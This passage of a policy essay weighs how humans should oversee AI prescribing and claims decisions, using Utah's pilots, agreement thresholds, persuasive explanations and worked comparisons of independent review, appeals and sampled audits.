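For mild acne this seems acceptable. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and must block or refer severe cases, pregnant patients and anyone under 18. Patients can speak to a physician for free at any hour. Most mistakes with a skin cream are easy to correct, and few people would say a patient is owed a physician's considered judgement about one. Refills for chronic conditions are a less clear case. The Utah Medical Licensing Board warns that patients who keep refilling without assessment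 may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

The state's rule for reducing review is more worrying. To leave the first stage, a pilot like Nolla's must show that physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time. But if the claims software in the example is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it exactly 95% of the time. The less discerning reviewers in the table agree with it more often, so a pilot that used them would exceed the threshold by more.

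A higher threshold doesn't solve this. In a Utah pilot for psychiatric refills, Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. The reviewer in the example would agree with the software 97.1% of the time on average without explanations, which is below the threshold, but 98.6% of the time with persuasive explanations, which is above it, even though the software is no better. Explanations that make physicians agree could therefore help end the physicians' review.

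Utah has other safeguards. Nolla's AI must not miss any case it should have blocked, and independent auditors are to stress-test the pilots. In early data from the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to state slides. This comparison is more informative than a fixed threshold, but clinicians who have all seen the AI's recommendation may agree with each other because of it. The state would learn more if some of them assessed the patient before seeing the recommendation.

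A licensed physician remains the prescriber of record, even for prescriptions no physician has read. Companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and patients can still sue, which helps with compensation. But it would be unfair to blame a physician personally for a prescription she never saw. She could fairly be held responsible for setting a bad protocol or for neglecting the samples she was supposed to check. The health law professor Michelle Mello notes in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the doctor who signs is normally responsible, and that courts have not worked out whether the company behind the AI is too. The American College of Physicians wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone considers reducing physician review.

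### Other places for the human

Crootof and colleagues recommend that policymakers regulate the whole system of people and software, "rather than carelessly placing a human in the loop". Under that approach, people could do something other than approve recommendations one by one.

The required human could judge every case without seeing the AI's answer. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes having a human and an AI assess each case independently, with a second human deciding if they disagree, so at least one person backs every final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses more than 50,000 human choices to compare this method with giving people AI advice and an explanation. The independent method was more accurate except where people did no better than a coin flip.

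It wouldn't necessarily beat the AI alone. Suppose the claims software is right 95% of the time, each clinician is right with probability h, and everyone's errors are independent. Since the majority of the three decides, accuracy is:

1.9h − 0.9h²

With h = 0.80, this gives 9,440 right decisions, still fewer than the software's 9,500. With h = 0.85, it gives about 9,650. The method overtakes the software when h is about 0.81, or higher if the clinicians tend to make the same mistakes as the software or each other. It preserves independent human judgement but gives up the labour savings, because the first clinician judges all 10,000 claims and, with h = 0.85, the second judges another 1,850.

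People can instead focus on setting the rules. Regulators and clinicians in Utah decided which treatments Nolla's AI may offer and which patients it must refer. A good rule also protects patients whose files a tired reviewer would have skimmed. It is fair to hold the people who set the rule responsible for results they should have expected, and under Green's proposal they would have to justify the system publicly before using it. But they never consider the individual patient whose circumstances the rule doesn't fit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that people who review only a system's overall performance notice harm to individuals late.

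Appeals bring that patient to someone's attention. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, propose that human experts review algorithmic decisions on appeal, because there are so many decisions and the public is reluctant to give up human judgement. Spending three minutes on each of 10,000 claims takes 500 hours. If 500 patients appealed, the same time would allow an hour for each, enough to read the file, phone the therapy clinic and answer the patient's objection. A hearing gives her much more than a signature does, and she may supply facts that the software lacked. But appeals do nothing for people who don't make them, and hardly anyone appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

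A person who meets the patient before the decision can also find new facts. Doctronic's AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but a pharmacist can (Drug Topics, 2026). By giving the software new facts, she can improve the decision even if it weighs evidence better than she does. She is also well placed to listen to the patient. But to help the patient, she needs the power to change the decision or a way to make the software account for what she learned. Meeting every patient is slow and expensive, so these meetings make most sense where a mistake would be serious and the records are likely to be incomplete.

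Checking a sample of past decisions is the cheapest of these options, but it protects individuals the least. Its purpose is to measure how often the system fails. The review doesn't hold anyone up, so an employer can give the reviewer an hour for each decision and hide the AI's answer and explanation until she has decided for herself. Persuasion is then much less of a problem than for someone who has to approve decisions as they arrive.

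A sample can still miss rare faults. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 100 is seriously wrong, and physicians check a random 10%. They have about a 63% chance of finding at least one error that month if they recognise every error they see, and about 18% if they recognise one in five. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests auditing a sample of cases where a reviewer agreed with the AI, to check for rubber-stamping.

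It recommends combining several kinds of oversight according to the stakes. For an acne cream, sensible rules, regular sampling of decisions and a physician on request may be enough. For a refusal of surgery, Medicare could require a clinician to speak to the patient before the software's recommendation takes effect, and have someone else hear any appeal. The clinician would still sometimes disagree with the software when it was right, but the patient would have had a chance to mention the physical therapy.
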